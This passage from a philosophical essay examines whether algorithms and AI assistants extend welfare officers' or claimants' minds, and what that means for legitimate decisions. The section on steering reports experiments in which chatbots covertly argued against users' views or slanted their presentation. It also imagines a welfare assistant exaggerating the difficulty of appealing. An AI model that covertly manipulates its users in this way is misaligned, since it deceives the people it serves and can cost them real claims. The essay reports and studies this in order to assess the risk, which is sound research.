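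These criteria are easier to test than those of 1998, but meeting them doesn't clearly establish that the system is part of the person. Two colleagues who have shared an office for years may also have adapted to each other and predict each other well. To argue that the system is part of the person, Zhao relies on functionalism and the hypothesis that, for many mental functions, a system that reproduces the behaviour lacks nothing essential. A critic like Adams or Aizawa would reject that hypothesis. Even a perfect copy of an officer's judgment might be a second decision-maker rather than part of the officer. Zhao's examples include agents that companies build from a worker's messages and past decisions to answer colleagues and approve requests on the worker's behalf. Hernández-Orallo and Vold would probably call many of these outsourcing, because the agent can do the work while the worker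 is elsewhere.

### The officer's score and the officer's assistant

An experiment with a chatbot suggests one more test, which is whether the user of a tool decides to consult it. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) built "Digital Andy", a language model that answers questions using passages from 58 of Clark's publications. They asked whether this outside store extended the model, as Otto's notebook extends him, and concluded that it did not, mainly because of what they call the *agency problem*. Otto decides to consult his notebook, but a separate program looked up the passages and passed them to the model, which had no part in the search. The authors do not all agree on how much this matters, and newer models that decide when to search avoid the problem.

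A welfare officer is in much the same position as Digital Andy when her office's system scores every claim for fraud and puts the results on her screen whether or not she wants them. Heersmink's dimensions support the same conclusion. The table roughly compares Otto's notebook, the fraud model, and an imagined AI assistant that has helped the officer draft letters and search files every day for a year.

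| Dimension | Otto's notebook | Fraud model | Officer's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow | Two-way | One-way | Reciprocal |
| Access | Always in his pocket | At work | At work, while the office pays for it |
| Durability | Years | Until the office replaces it | A year so far, with updates |
| Trust | Automatic | Varies between officers | Usual, with some checking |
| Ease of use | He no longer thinks about it | She only reads a number | High after practice |
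| Ease of understanding | His own words | A clear number with unclear grounds | Clear sentences with unclear origins |
| Tailoring to the user | Complete | None | Considerable |
| Change in the user's abilities | Large | Small | Possibly large |

The fraud model is a poor candidate on almost any version of the thesis. It runs before the officer opens the file, it is the same for all her colleagues, and she never endorsed its scores. Hernández-Orallo and Vold's category of outsourcing fits it well. The assistant is a much better candidate, though it is more plausibly part of how she thinks than a store of her beliefs. Even then, Rupert and Sterelny would say that everything in the assistant's column is compatible with very good scaffolding.

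An agency might still find it convenient to describe both systems as extensions of its staff. Hernández-Orallo and Vold warn that if regulators restrict only autonomous systems, organisations may use extended humans to get around the rules, and that the people involved could become "zombies". A law that forbids solely automated suspensions would prevent very little if the office could count the fraud model as part of the officer who signs them.

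## If the algorithm is part of the official's mind, does the official understand the decision?

An agency that counted its fraud model as part of an officer's mind could get around a ban on automated decisions. It could also claim that its decisions were no longer opaque, because the officer now understood whatever her software understood. Danaher considers a similar reply to his own argument, on behalf of citizens who use their own algorithms. His example is his email folder, which holds his exchanges with family, friends and colleagues. He relies on it so often to remember things that it might count as an extension of his memory. If memory can extend into an email folder, perhaps understanding can extend into an algorithm.

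Applied to a welfare officer, the reply has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The software is part of the officer's mind.
2. The software grasps the grounds for suspending a payment.
3. Whatever a part of her mind grasps, she grasps.
4. So she comprehends the decision, and because the software's judgment is her own, she takes part in it too.

The first premise is doubtful for a fraud model that sends the same kind of score to everyone in the office. To give the reply its best chance, suppose instead that each officer has had her own scoring assistant for years. She uses it on every claim and corrects it, and they have adapted to each other.

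### Danaher's two answers

Danaher first answers that the extended mind thesis is too controversial to support a solution to a serious political problem. This standard would rule out almost every claim in political philosophy, including his own claim that legitimate procedures must be comprehensible. States also punish people for crimes even though philosophers disagree about whether anyone has free will.

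The answer is stronger when combined with Estlund's requirement that coercion have a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. A claimant can reasonably believe, as several philosophers in the debate do, that her officer's mind does not extend beyond the skull. If the office needs the extended mind thesis to show that anyone understood the suspension, it has no justification that she must accept.

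The second answer is that legitimate participation requires conscious understanding of the rational basis for a decision. Someone who does a complicated sum on a calculator does not consciously represent the steps, and Danaher sees no reason why other software should be different. This is an objection to the third premise, because a calculator might be part of a person's mind without giving her this understanding.

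Riva (2025), in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, counts a calculator as "part of our cognitive process", and Danaher could agree. Riva extends the idea to "System 0", a layer of AI that filters and ranks information before a person begins to think about it. People normally notice this layer only when it breaks down. An AI assistant that chooses which documents appear at the top of an officer's file is an example. Even if the sorting is part of her mind, she would struggle to describe it to a claimant.

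### Conscious processing or good reasons?

People are not conscious of most of what their own brains do either. In *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, Clark (2015) gives the example of a hollow mask seen from behind. The nose points away from the viewer, but from a modest distance it seems to stick out, because the brain expects faces to be convex and this expectation overrides the visual evidence. The viewer sees a face but is not aware of the process that makes it look convex. Clark also cites evidence that people can choose strategies and suppress habits without being aware of doing so. If legitimate participation in a decision required awareness of every step, no human official would meet the requirement.

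Danaher can avoid this problem, because he asks for conscious understanding of a decision's rational basis, which need not include every step. But then the calculator is a poor example. Suppose an officer adds up the balances of three bank accounts on a calculator and refuses a claim because the total exceeds the savings limit. She has not followed the machine's arithmetic, but she knows what she added and which rule the total breaks. If the claimant replies that one account belongs to her daughter, the officer can see why that matters. An officer who relies on a fraud score may not know what went into it, or why those inputs would be evidence of fraud.

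A better demand is therefore that the officer must be able to give reasons and defend them against the claimant's reply, even if she did not have them consciously in mind when she decided. An experienced officer may sense at once that a payslip is wrong and work out only when somebody asks that its dates do not match.

The third premise fails this test even for parts of the mind inside the skull. The brain judges distance partly by comparing the images from the two eyes, but people can catch a ball without understanding any geometry. If a surgeon could implant the scoring assistant in the officer's brain, the officer might experience its scores as hunches. She would be like Queen Oona in Chomanski's *Know-how*, who gives accurate verdicts but cannot explain them. At most, then, the extended mind thesis turns *Defer*, in which the queen adopts a sage's verdicts, into *Know-how*. That would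 answer the complaint that the officer had handed her judgment to something else, but it would not give the claimant any grounds to contest.

A defender might add a language model to the assistant so that it could give reasons and respond to the claimant's objections. If those were the real reasons for the decision, and the officer and assistant together changed the decision when an objection was good, they might well meet the demand. But an officer with an equally good assistant that was not part of her mind would meet it too, because meeting the demand would depend entirely on the quality of the reasons.

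### The conflict over automatic trust

Another difficulty for the thesis is how much the officer should trust her assistant. Clark and Chalmers required Otto to automatically endorse what he found in his notebook. In a later version of the condition, which Palermos quotes in *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration*, information from the tool should "not usually be subject to critical scrutiny", because people seldom investigate their own memories. Clark compares memory to a person's hands, which she rarely thinks about unless something is wrong with them.

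Margondai and colleagues, however, identify automatic endorsement as the main way teams of people and AI fail. Human review protects claimants only if the officer is willing to doubt the score. The more automatically she endorses it, as the condition for an extended mind requires, the worse she is likely to be at review.

Clark finds a similar conflict in the theory of knowledge. Many philosophers think that a true belief is knowledge only if the believer's own ability explains why she got it right. In one example, a man called Temp judges the temperature of a room by a thermometer. The thermometer is broken, but a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room's temperature to match the reading. Temp is always right, but he does not seem to know the temperature, because the room's temperature follows the thermometer.

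A welfare office could put its officers in a position somewhat like Temp's. Suppose it suspends benefits for everyone with a high score and records a case as fraud whenever the person doesn't answer its letters. Some of those who don't answer will be ill, or will have moved or given up. The files will then show that high scores nearly always meant fraud, partly because the office counted unanswered letters as fraud. Officers who trust the assistant because of this record will be relying in part on how the office files its cases.

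Temp could gain knowledge by learning about the helper and judging the arrangement dependable. But he would then be treating the thermometer as equipment to investigate, which is not how people treat their memories. Similarly, if Otto examines his notebook critically, it looks less like part of him, and if he never does, he seems unable to gain knowledge from it. Clark describes the dilemma as a choice between "knowing Otto or extended Otto, but not both". He wants to escape it because it would be odd if a tool could extend a person's beliefs but never her knowledge.

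### Trust that would notice a failure

Palermos argues that a person can be justified in trusting a reliable process without having reasons to think it reliable, as long as she would notice if something went wrong. She reaches this position by using the process habitually and finding no notable problems with it. Palermos contrasts this with an example from the philosopher John Greco, in which a student picks the correct method for a maths problem on a whim. Her answer is right but does not count as knowledge, because she could just as easily have picked a wrong method.

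Palermos holds that the process must also interact with the rest of the person's thinking. Pritchard (2018), in *Extended virtue epistemology*, gives eyesight as an example. What someone sees may bring back a memory that makes her look again somewhere else, and if the memory and what she sees conflict, she may discount one or wait for more evidence. A scoring assistant could work like this for an officer who compares its scores with her memory of similar claims.

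On this account, the officer can usually trust the scores automatically, as long as she stops trusting them when they start to go wrong. This works well where mistakes quickly become obvious. Clark mentions people who receive replacement lenses for cataracts without knowing why the lenses are reliable. If the lenses distorted distances, these people would soon misjudge a step. But a welfare officer who wrongly stops a payment may never hear about the mistake, so her lack of doubts is very weak evidence that the assistant works.

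Earned trust can also outlast the conditions that justified it. Danaher warns that people may start out knowing why a group of experts deserves deference, then lose sight of those reasons and keep deferring. A single software update could remove the conditions that justified officers' trust in an algorithm. The office would therefore have to tell officers how appeals against their decisions ended, and recheck a sample of scores after each update.

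A welfare office could also test whether its officers are still alert. Clark describes airport scanners that occasionally project a false image of a suspicious object, because the work is boring and operators' attention lapses. The office could similarly give officers test files with known answers, so that they trust most scores but keep looking for bad ones.

In Clark's own solution, a person can adjust to failures without consciously noticing them. It relies on a theory that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and estimates how reliable each source is, so that it gives less weight to vision in fog. In Clark's variation on the Temp story, the helper takes Wednesdays off, and Temp's brain learns to disregard the thermometer on those days without Temp becoming aware of it. Trust can then be automatic and still respond to reliability, so Otto can have both his extended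 mind and his knowledge.

This is a plausible account of how someone could know things through a tool, but it is a poor safeguard in a welfare office. An officer whose brain silently discounted some scores could not tell anyone about it, and a supervisor could not correct her. Clark cites research on implicit bias to show that people can learn associations without being aware of them, but the officer might learn in the same way to trust high scores more readily for groups she already suspects. Clark accepts that conscious scrutiny is useful. Someone who gets an implausible total from a calculator can ask whether the device is faulty or she mistyped a number. Clark calls such scrutiny "icing on the cake" for having a mind, but an officer cannot answer a claimant without it.

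### Which kinds of knowledge can a tool extend?

Pritchard accepts that knowledge can extend into technology, but only knowledge that does not depend on reasons the person can produce. Pritchard argues that intellectual virtues, such as open-mindedness and conscientiousness, cannot extend into technology either. Pritchard imagines a device that challenges its user whenever she jumps to a conclusion. With long use, the device may become part of one of her abilities. But once she uses it deliberately, because she cares about the truth and has concluded that the device helps her reach it, it is again a tool rather than part of her ability.

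Pritchard also imagines a pupil who can call up a vast range of facts through a device she uses as naturally as her memory. She knows these facts but never questions them or uses them to inquire further. Pritchard thinks an education system that produced her would be seriously deficient. An office that trained its staff only to receive accurate scores would have a similar fault. On this view, an officer might know through her assistant that a claim is unsound, but she herself would still have to supply the reasons for suspending it.

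Smart, Andrada and Clowes (2022), in *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*, reject the assumption behind the conflict, that a tool must be "transparent", or go unnoticed in use, to be part of the mind. If they are right, an officer could doubt and test her assistant while it remained part of her mind. This removes much of the conflict, but it also makes the thesis less useful to the agency. A tool could be part of the officer's mind whether she tests it or blindly obeys it, so showing that it is part of her mind would not show that she uses it well.

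In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) treat AI as part of a person's own thinking but still want limits on it. They see the danger in "unstructured delegation", in which people hand over evaluation without clear boundaries. The boundaries they propose include requiring justification, signalling uncertainty and using diverse sources, all of which would help the officer. But they also argue that safety has to come from people and AI regulating each other, and cannot come from controlling an external system. That fits a private assistant better than one used for public decisions, because the claimant is outside the mutual regulation between officer and AI and needs a judge or regulator who is also outside it.

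### What the claimant receives

Even if the extended-mind reply succeeds and the officer understands every ground for the suspension, that understanding does not help the claimant if her letter says only that an officer has found her claim to be high-risk.

The objection from publicity is that an official's own understanding is not enough, because Estlund requires reasons that the people affected can understand. Danaher notes that even experts who understood their own reasons might be unable to make the public understand them. Counting the algorithm as part of the official's mind does not solve this problem, because it is still not part of the claimant's mind.

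A court can order an agency to hand over its software for inspection, but it cannot search an official's memory. If the algorithm counted as part of the official's mind, the agency might claim the same protection for it, which could make the decision even harder to examine. The public's interest in inspecting official software is therefore a reason to treat the algorithm as equipment, whichever theory of the mind is best.

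Publicity does not always require the official to understand the decision. An office could send the claimant a clear statement of the rule and facts it used, even if the clerk who posted the letter had never read it. But when the claimant writes back, someone at the office must be able to tell whether her answer is good.

### Three welfare officers

Anna, Beth and Carol all use scoring assistants and have the authority to suspend payments. A claim comes in with a score of 81, above the office's threshold of 75. The claimant reported her earnings late, moved house and opened a new bank account within two weeks, because she was leaving a violent partner. The officers do not know this.

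Anna obeys every score, so she suspends the payment. Beth has learned from past mistakes that the assistant scores people too high when they have just moved, so she ignores the score of 81 and keeps paying. Carol reruns the claim with one item changed at a time and finds that the late report, the new address and the new account raised the score. She asks the claimant about them, receives a letter from a women's refuge, and keeps paying.

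Beth's case is the hardest to judge, because she gets this claim right. Suppose a second claim also scores 81 and has none of the warning signs she has learned to look for. She suspends it, and the claimant has in fact hidden some earnings. When he asks what he did wrong, Beth can say only that the assistant is usually right about claims like his. She may know that his claim is unsound, but she does not understand why. Carol would have worked out what that score was based on, too.

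The table shows what each view implies about the officers' reliance on scores.

| View | Anna obeys | Beth knows when it fails | Carol reconstructs the grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and Chalmers's conditions | Assistant may be part of her mind | May be part of her mind while she trusts it automatically | Looks more like equipment while she examines it |
| Palermos | No knowledge, since she would not notice a failure | Knowledge, if she hears about mistakes | Knowledge |
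| Pritchard | No knowledge, since nothing could correct her trust | Knowledge, possibly extended | Knowledge with reasons, using an instrument |
| Danaher | No understanding | No understanding of the second suspension | Understanding |
| Publicity | Fails | Fails for the second claimant | Met only if she tells the claimant the grounds |

Anna differs from the maths student because her reliance on the assistant is a settled habit, not a whim. But she would follow a broken assistant just as readily, so neither Palermos nor Pritchard could easily credit her with knowledge, even when the score is right. Yet her assistant meets the 1998 conditions for being part of the mind better than any other officer's does, so an agency that used those conditions to defend its decisions would be relying on its least careful officer.

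Carol's method may show her that a score rests on bad grounds for a suspension, such as the claimant's postcode, and she can then disregard the score. A more complex assistant might combine so many factors that changing one at a time told her little, and years of using it would not make its grounds any clearer to her. She could still check the second claimant's payroll records, find the earnings he had hidden, and suspend his payment for that reason.

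## Could citizens take part through AI assistants of their own?

Carol asked the claimant about her move and her new bank account before deciding, but a claimant whose file goes to Anna gets a suspension letter and has to work out for herself what went wrong. Because the quality of human review depends on the officer, Danaher looks for ways to give power directly to the people whom algorithms affect. He considers improving their brains, letting them watch the authorities with their own devices, and giving each of them an algorithm as a partner. Few people had such a partner in 2016, but today anyone with a smartphone can photograph a letter from the welfare office and ask a chatbot what it means.

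### Better brains

Danaher himself had proposed *epistemic enhancement* in 2013, meaning the use of drugs, brain stimulators and implants to improve people's ability to acquire knowledge, including moral knowledge. People who could remember more facts, process more information and control distorting emotions would be better able to follow public decisions. If everyone had access to the technology, no small group could claim power because it alone understood them. Enhancement might also reduce unconscious bias, which would weaken Tal Zarsky's argument for keeping human intuition out of official decisions.

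By 2016, Danaher found the proposal unpersuasive. The philosopher Nicholas Agar distinguishes *modest* enhancement, which brings people to or slightly beyond the best human performance, from *radical* enhancement, which takes them far beyond it. Modest enhancement could in principle make every citizen as capable as today's experts, so that nobody would have to defer to an elite. But even enhanced citizens could not follow a model that combines too many factors for any human mind. Danaher would therefore combine enhancement with a law that limits the state to systems the most capable people can review.

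The combination still needs a technology that works, but stimulants such as modafinil seem to have at most small effects on healthy people's thinking. Poor people would need access to it as well as rich people. They would also need teaching, because a drug cannot teach anyone how a fraud model works. For someone whose payment has stopped, missing facts are usually the bigger problem. Even with a perfect memory, Anna's claimant would not know that the office had treated her change of address as a sign of fraud.

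### Watching the authorities

Advocates of sousveillance, such as the inventor Steve Mann and the writer David Brin, want citizens to turn recording technology on the people who watch them. Mann argues that people treated unfairly by a bureaucracy could then present documentary evidence as well as their own testimony. If an officer told a claimant on the phone that she could report her March earnings in April, a recording would prove it. She could also use freedom of information laws to get the office's internal rules and show that the officer had broken them.

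Danaher replies that recordings are only data, and somebody still has to understand the decision. Sousveillance might work against officials who collect the evidence and do the reasoning themselves, but it cannot reveal why a model gave a claim a score of 81, because filming doesn't capture how the model calculated it.

He is right about the score, but a claimant may not need to explain it. Many Robodebt recipients could have disproved their debts with old payslips, if they had kept them and had known that the office was averaging their income. Personal records are useful against an opaque system whenever the decision depends on a fact they can prove, but most people have no one to tell them which record matters.

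### An assistant for the claimant

Danaher calls a partnership *non-integrative* if the algorithm stays outside the person's body. He imagines a private AI assistant that helps its user understand the other algorithms that affect her life, so that she no longer has to rely on experts.

Suppose Anna's claimant gives her suspension letter to an assistant on her phone. The assistant explains which rule the office applied and how long she has to appeal. It asks for her payslips and bank statements, finds that the office misdated one of her reports, and drafts a letter. Chomanski compared the effort of understanding an algorithm to the price of a helicopter ride to a public meeting. An assistant could greatly reduce that effort for the parts of a decision that rest on rules and records, even if it could not explain the model.

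Good trials of citizens' own AI assistants are hard to find. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper about access to American food assistance, mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots, when accurate, helped caseworkers answer factual questions. This helps claimants only indirectly. The closest evidence on people who act for themselves comes from courts.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million civil cases filed in US federal courts from 2008 to 2025. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer had been almost flat for years, but it rose from 11.33 percent before ChatGPT's release to 16.94 percent afterwards. Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI drafting in complaints about civil rights and certain other statutes. Complaints with these signs cited more law than the others and came more often from first-time plaintiffs. But courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them,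 compared with 53.6 percent of the others, and the plaintiffs who filed them did not win more often.

These are associations, and AI may have encouraged people with weaker cases to sue, so the difference does not show that the same person would do worse with an assistant. It does show that a complaint can look more professional without being more successful. The rise was also largely absent among benefit claimants. In Social Security cases, which mostly challenge refusals of disability benefits, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer fell by 2.31 percentage points. But most disputes over benefits end long before they reach a federal court, and an assistant might help more at earlier stages.

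People who have used AI for legal problems report mixed results. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) examined Reddit posts about such use, 44.4 percent of which concerned disputes with companies or institutions. Users reported a favourable outcome in half of the disputes where neither side had a lawyer, but in only 25.8 percent of those where the other side had one. Nobody checked these accounts against court records. Still, a welfare office can usually call on lawyers, so its claimants are more like the users who faced a lawyer.

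An assistant also depends on what its user tells it. In a small experiment for *LexPilot* (2026), 16 students read the facts of a real Chinese civil case for two minutes and then described it from memory to a legal assistant. Law students mentioned 86.6 percent of the details that experts considered key, while the other students mentioned 68.1 percent in messages that were almost as long. If the letter is only about late earnings, Anna's claimant may not think to say that she had just left a violent partner. A good assistant would have to ask why she moved, as Carol did.

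### When everyone can appeal

Assistants may also affect appeals in general. British tribunals that hear appeals against official decisions have record backlogs, and Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, ask whether the use of AI is part of the explanation. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that public bodies are struggling with an "AI clog" of complaints. Britain's Upper Tribunal, which is worried about false evidence as well as volume, has warned that AI's ability to generate documents could pose "an existential threat to the integrity of the immigration appeal system" (Rose, 2026, *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns*).

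A long queue is worst for people who have no income while they wait, and a tribunal that has seen many forged letters may start to doubt genuine ones. But a small number of appeals doesn't show that decisions are good. Tribunals corrected hardly any Robodebts, largely because so few recipients knew how to appeal. Thousands of appeals brought through assistants, all with the same complaint about averaging, would have overwhelmed the tribunals and made it much harder for the government to treat each loss as an isolated case.

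### Who has the data?

Danaher's first objection to personal assistants is that data-mining mostly benefits those who control large collections of data, such as companies, governments and universities. A citizen with her own data-mining software has very little data to use it on.

This seriously limits what an assistant can discover. It can compare a claimant's payslips with the office's figures, but it cannot tell from one file that the model flags people with irregular earnings more often than others. The objection is weaker when the dispute is about the claimant's own life, because she often knows more about that than the office does.

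To challenge the system as a whole, people usually need evidence that the agency holds. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies disputes over algorithms by how much of this evidence the challengers could get and whether they succeeded. Challengers had full access and succeeded in several benefits cases, including Robodebt, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and a dispute in Idaho over Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. A challenge to Indiana's automated welfare system failed without any access. Access is not always necessary, since California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits although the challengers had none. Causation may also run the other way, because a scandal big enough to end a scheme tends to force out documents. Robodebt's full record emerged through a royal commission rather than through citizens' own software.

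One way around the data problem is for the agency to provide the assistant. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes an AI interface that would explain an agency's decision to the claimant, tell her what further evidence would strengthen her case, and guide her through the steps of an appeal. The agency already has her file, so she would not have to reconstruct it. The proposal includes safeguards against explanations that the agency invents afterwards to discourage appeals. The interface would not advise people whether to appeal, partly because of laws against practising law without a licence. A claimant could reasonably get her file and the rules from the agency's interface, but she would want independent advice on whether to appeal, since the agency would be her opponent.

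### Who builds the assistant?

Few people could build an assistant themselves. Danaher's second objection is that they would have to rely on those who can, which brings back rule by experts. A claimant might come to depend on a software company's specialists instead of the office's.

Such a company can fail its users by giving them wrong information. The best recent evidence concerns elections, where researchers can check answers against published rules. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni put ordinary voters' questions about ten US states to six leading chatbots in June 2026. They judged 29 percent of the English answers incomplete, outdated or wrong, and thought 12 percent could seriously mislead a voter. The best model gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time and the worst 61 percent. All six did worse in Spanish, where the overall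 rate was 55 percent, compared with 71 percent in English. That gap matters for welfare too, since people who struggle with the official language may need an assistant most.

A test closer to the November election found similar problems. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), The Washington Post asked six popular chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to give the congressional district in 48 percent of cases, and ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. Many errors came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated, even though OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, had promoted partnerships to supply their chatbots with trusted election information.

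These tests used demanding questions. De la Fuente and colleagues chose several states whose rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so their figures probably overstate the average error rate. The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it is important to ask what voters would otherwise do, since most will not spend hours in the county clerk's office. Better sources also seem to help. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a preregistered experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, which tested an AI voter guide built on nonpartisan data from the election website Ballotpedia. People who used the guide reported a stronger intention to vote and chose candidates closer to their own policy views. A welfare assistant could draw on current benefit rules and past tribunal decisions instead of the open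 internet.

### Could the assistant steer its user?

A company could also use an assistant to influence people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. AI changed people's views on British policy issues by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters included four world champions and had prepared for about eight hours. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI by 21.3 pence.

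AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which conversations contained more inaccurate claims. Among people who answered again after five to ten months, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

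People in those experiments had signed up for a conversation in which someone would try to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to an untrustworthy assistant. In that study, 3,160 people used a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had shifted support for a specific proposal by an estimated 1 percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points.

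The covert version had little effect partly because basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40 percent of users in that group never had a conversation that mentioned it. This is reassuring if the worry is a company secretly changing its users' politics, but much less so for a claimant who asks whether she should appeal, because she has already raised the subject on which someone might want to influence her.

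Velez and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that fits her situation better. They paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had told to present social media favourably to some users and even-handedly to others. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument about basic income, and more than half the shift remained three weeks later. A welfare assistant that slightly exaggerated the difficulty of appealing could influence its users in the same way, and few of them would learn that they had given up a good case.

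A company that sold fraud detection to the welfare office and a personal assistant to the claimant would have a reason to keep the office happy, though most companies that build assistants have no obvious interest in whether a claimant gets her benefits back. Even if the company had no bad intentions, an assistant that used the same model as the office's software might overlook that software's mistakes. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related concern that if everyone uses the same few systems to make their case, the suppliers can influence disputes by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

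### Lessons from chess

Danaher's third objection is that the most successful human partners may be those who defer to the machine. His main example is chess.

In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where each man could consult a computer. Kasparov had recently beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, but this match ended 3–3. In 2005, an online "freestyle" tournament allowed players any kind of help. Some grandmasters entered with computers, but the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three ordinary machines. Kasparov attributed their success to a better method of working with the programs.

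The story was widely used to argue that people would still have a role alongside intelligent machines. Danaher accepted that human-computer teams played the best chess when he was writing. But he noted, following the economist Tyler Cowen, that the best teams were not those whose human members understood chess best. Top players could even be at a disadvantage because they were too inclined to second-guess the computer. If people succeed by deferring to the computer, partnership may leave them receiving good decisions without understanding or shaping them, which is what it was supposed to prevent.

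Chess programs have since improved so much that a human partner seems to add little or nothing. A free program on a phone can now beat the world champion, so a person who overrules it is far more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct one. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use computers, nearly all top-level games end in draws. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that human-AI combinations tend to do worse than the AI alone when the AI outperforms the human. Teams therefore had a clear advantage only during one stage in the development of chess programs, and the same may be true of legal drafting or the search for errors in a benefits file.

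Unlike a chess player, whose goal is set by the rules, a claimant has to decide what she wants. She might accept half the money today to pay her rent, or refuse it because she wants the office to remove a note that calls her dishonest. Her assistant may be better than she is at predicting what a tribunal will do, but she still has to decide which result she prefers. She also knows things about her life that aren't in any file.

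She can therefore defer to her assistant about deadlines, forms and precedents without giving up her part in the decision, much as people defer to lawyers. She loses that part if the assistant also chooses what to ask for. If the office's model suspended her payment, her assistant appealed automatically, and a second program at the office accepted the appeal, she might have her money back within hours. That would be a good outcome, but she would have taken no part in it.

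### Who should own a citizen's assistant?

If an assistant is merely a product, its owner can change it, raise its price or withdraw it, within the limits of consumer law. The extended mind thesis makes this look more serious. In a passage that Autonomy quotes, Chalmers compares the theft of a smartphone to an assault, because the phone may be part of its user. Will Stronge, who runs the Autonomy Institute, adds that technology companies determine what the phone does. On this view, someone who pays for a phone contract is renting part of her own mind, and advertisers have access to it.

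Stronge wants tools that serve basic mental functions to be common property. He proposes public funding, cooperative ownership, open standards, and perhaps a public AI agency that, like a national health service, would give everyone access. He also discusses Lazar's idea of *Universal Intermediaries*, AI systems that people would run on their own devices, with no company in between, and use to manage their dealings with other digital technology.

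Public ownership is awkward when the dispute is with the state, because a claimant would have good reason to distrust an assistant controlled by the government that had stopped her payment, even if a different ministry ran it. Legal aid is a better model, since the state can pay for a lawyer whose duty is to the client. An independent body could supply assistants on the same terms, with a ban on payments from agencies or vendors with an interest in the outcome.

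A system on the claimant's own device would protect her privacy better. Nobody could switch it off halfway through an appeal, and the office could not obtain her questions from a company's servers. But it might be weaker than the best systems that companies run in data centres, and she would need to install updates when the benefit rules changed. She would also still depend on whoever trained it, because running a model on her own device wouldn't enable her to inspect it.

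Claimants need these protections so that they can speak freely to whatever helps them with an appeal, as clients do to their lawyers. This reason does not depend on whether a phone can be part of someone's mind. A citizen's assistant also deserves more secrecy than an official's, because the citizen uses it to respond to the official's exercise of public power.

### Joining the body

Danaher's remaining proposal is an *integrative* partnership, in which the technology becomes part of the user's body. His examples include replacing parts of the brain with artificial ones and copying a mind onto a computer. He calls this highly speculative and notes that some people doubt it is even a coherent possibility. The brain implants now in human trials are far less ambitious. They translate brain signals into commands, mainly to help people with paralysis control computers or produce speech, and do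 not help users understand what another system is doing.

Danaher's deeper objection would apply even if the technology worked. Preserving a person in artificial form would not help her understand the state's algorithms, any more than a new heart would. To understand them from the inside, she might have to connect her consciousness to the systems and data that govern collective decisions, and so would everyone else. He doubts that the individual moral agent would survive this. The demand for participation comes from a liberal view of politics, which treats each person as a separate agent whose judgment deserves respect, and there might be no separate citizens left to exclude if the connection dissolved the boundaries between people.

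## Can a public institution think with its people and machines together?

Danaher's most extreme form of partnership would join citizens' minds to the systems that govern them. But groups such as public agencies regularly work out things that none of their members could work out alone, without joining their minds. If an agency as a whole could understand a decision that no single official understands, an opaque model might threaten legitimacy less than it seems to.

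### How a ship finds its position

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who worked in a US Navy laboratory, went to sea to study how individuals think in their ordinary surroundings. He chose navigation, which he knew from racing yachts. On his page about the resulting book, *Cognition in the Wild*, he recalls that until after his first study period aboard, he did not see how much it mattered that the thinking was spread across the crew.

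Near land, a team of up to ten people fixed the ship's position about every three minutes. Sailors on each side of the ship measured the directions of landmarks through sighting instruments. Others passed these bearings on and wrote them in a log, and a plotter drew them on a chart as lines that crossed at the ship's position. The sailors at the instruments did not need to know that position, and the plotter did not need to see the landmarks. The people who surveyed the coast and drew the chart had done much of the work long before.

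*Cognitive Assemblages* (Grumbach, 2026) describes a ship's position as the joint product of sailors, charts, instruments and procedures, not of one navigator's thinking. The theory of *distributed cognition* treats the whole arrangement as the system that thinks. The claim is only that someone who studied one sailor's mind would miss most of the calculation, and it does not require the ship to be conscious.

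The procedure also lets the crew catch errors. Three bearings taken at the same moment should cross at nearly one point. If the lines form a large triangle, the plotter knows something has gone wrong and can ask for new bearings, even without knowing who made the mistake.

### Courts as part of how people think

Gallagher (2013), in *The socially extended mind*, makes a bolder claim about institutions much larger than a ship's navigation team. He thinks even a legal system can be part of people's thinking, as a notebook is supposed to be part of Otto's. He calls such institutions *mental institutions*, which people use to think in ways they otherwise could not. For example, nobody could judge a contract void without contract law.

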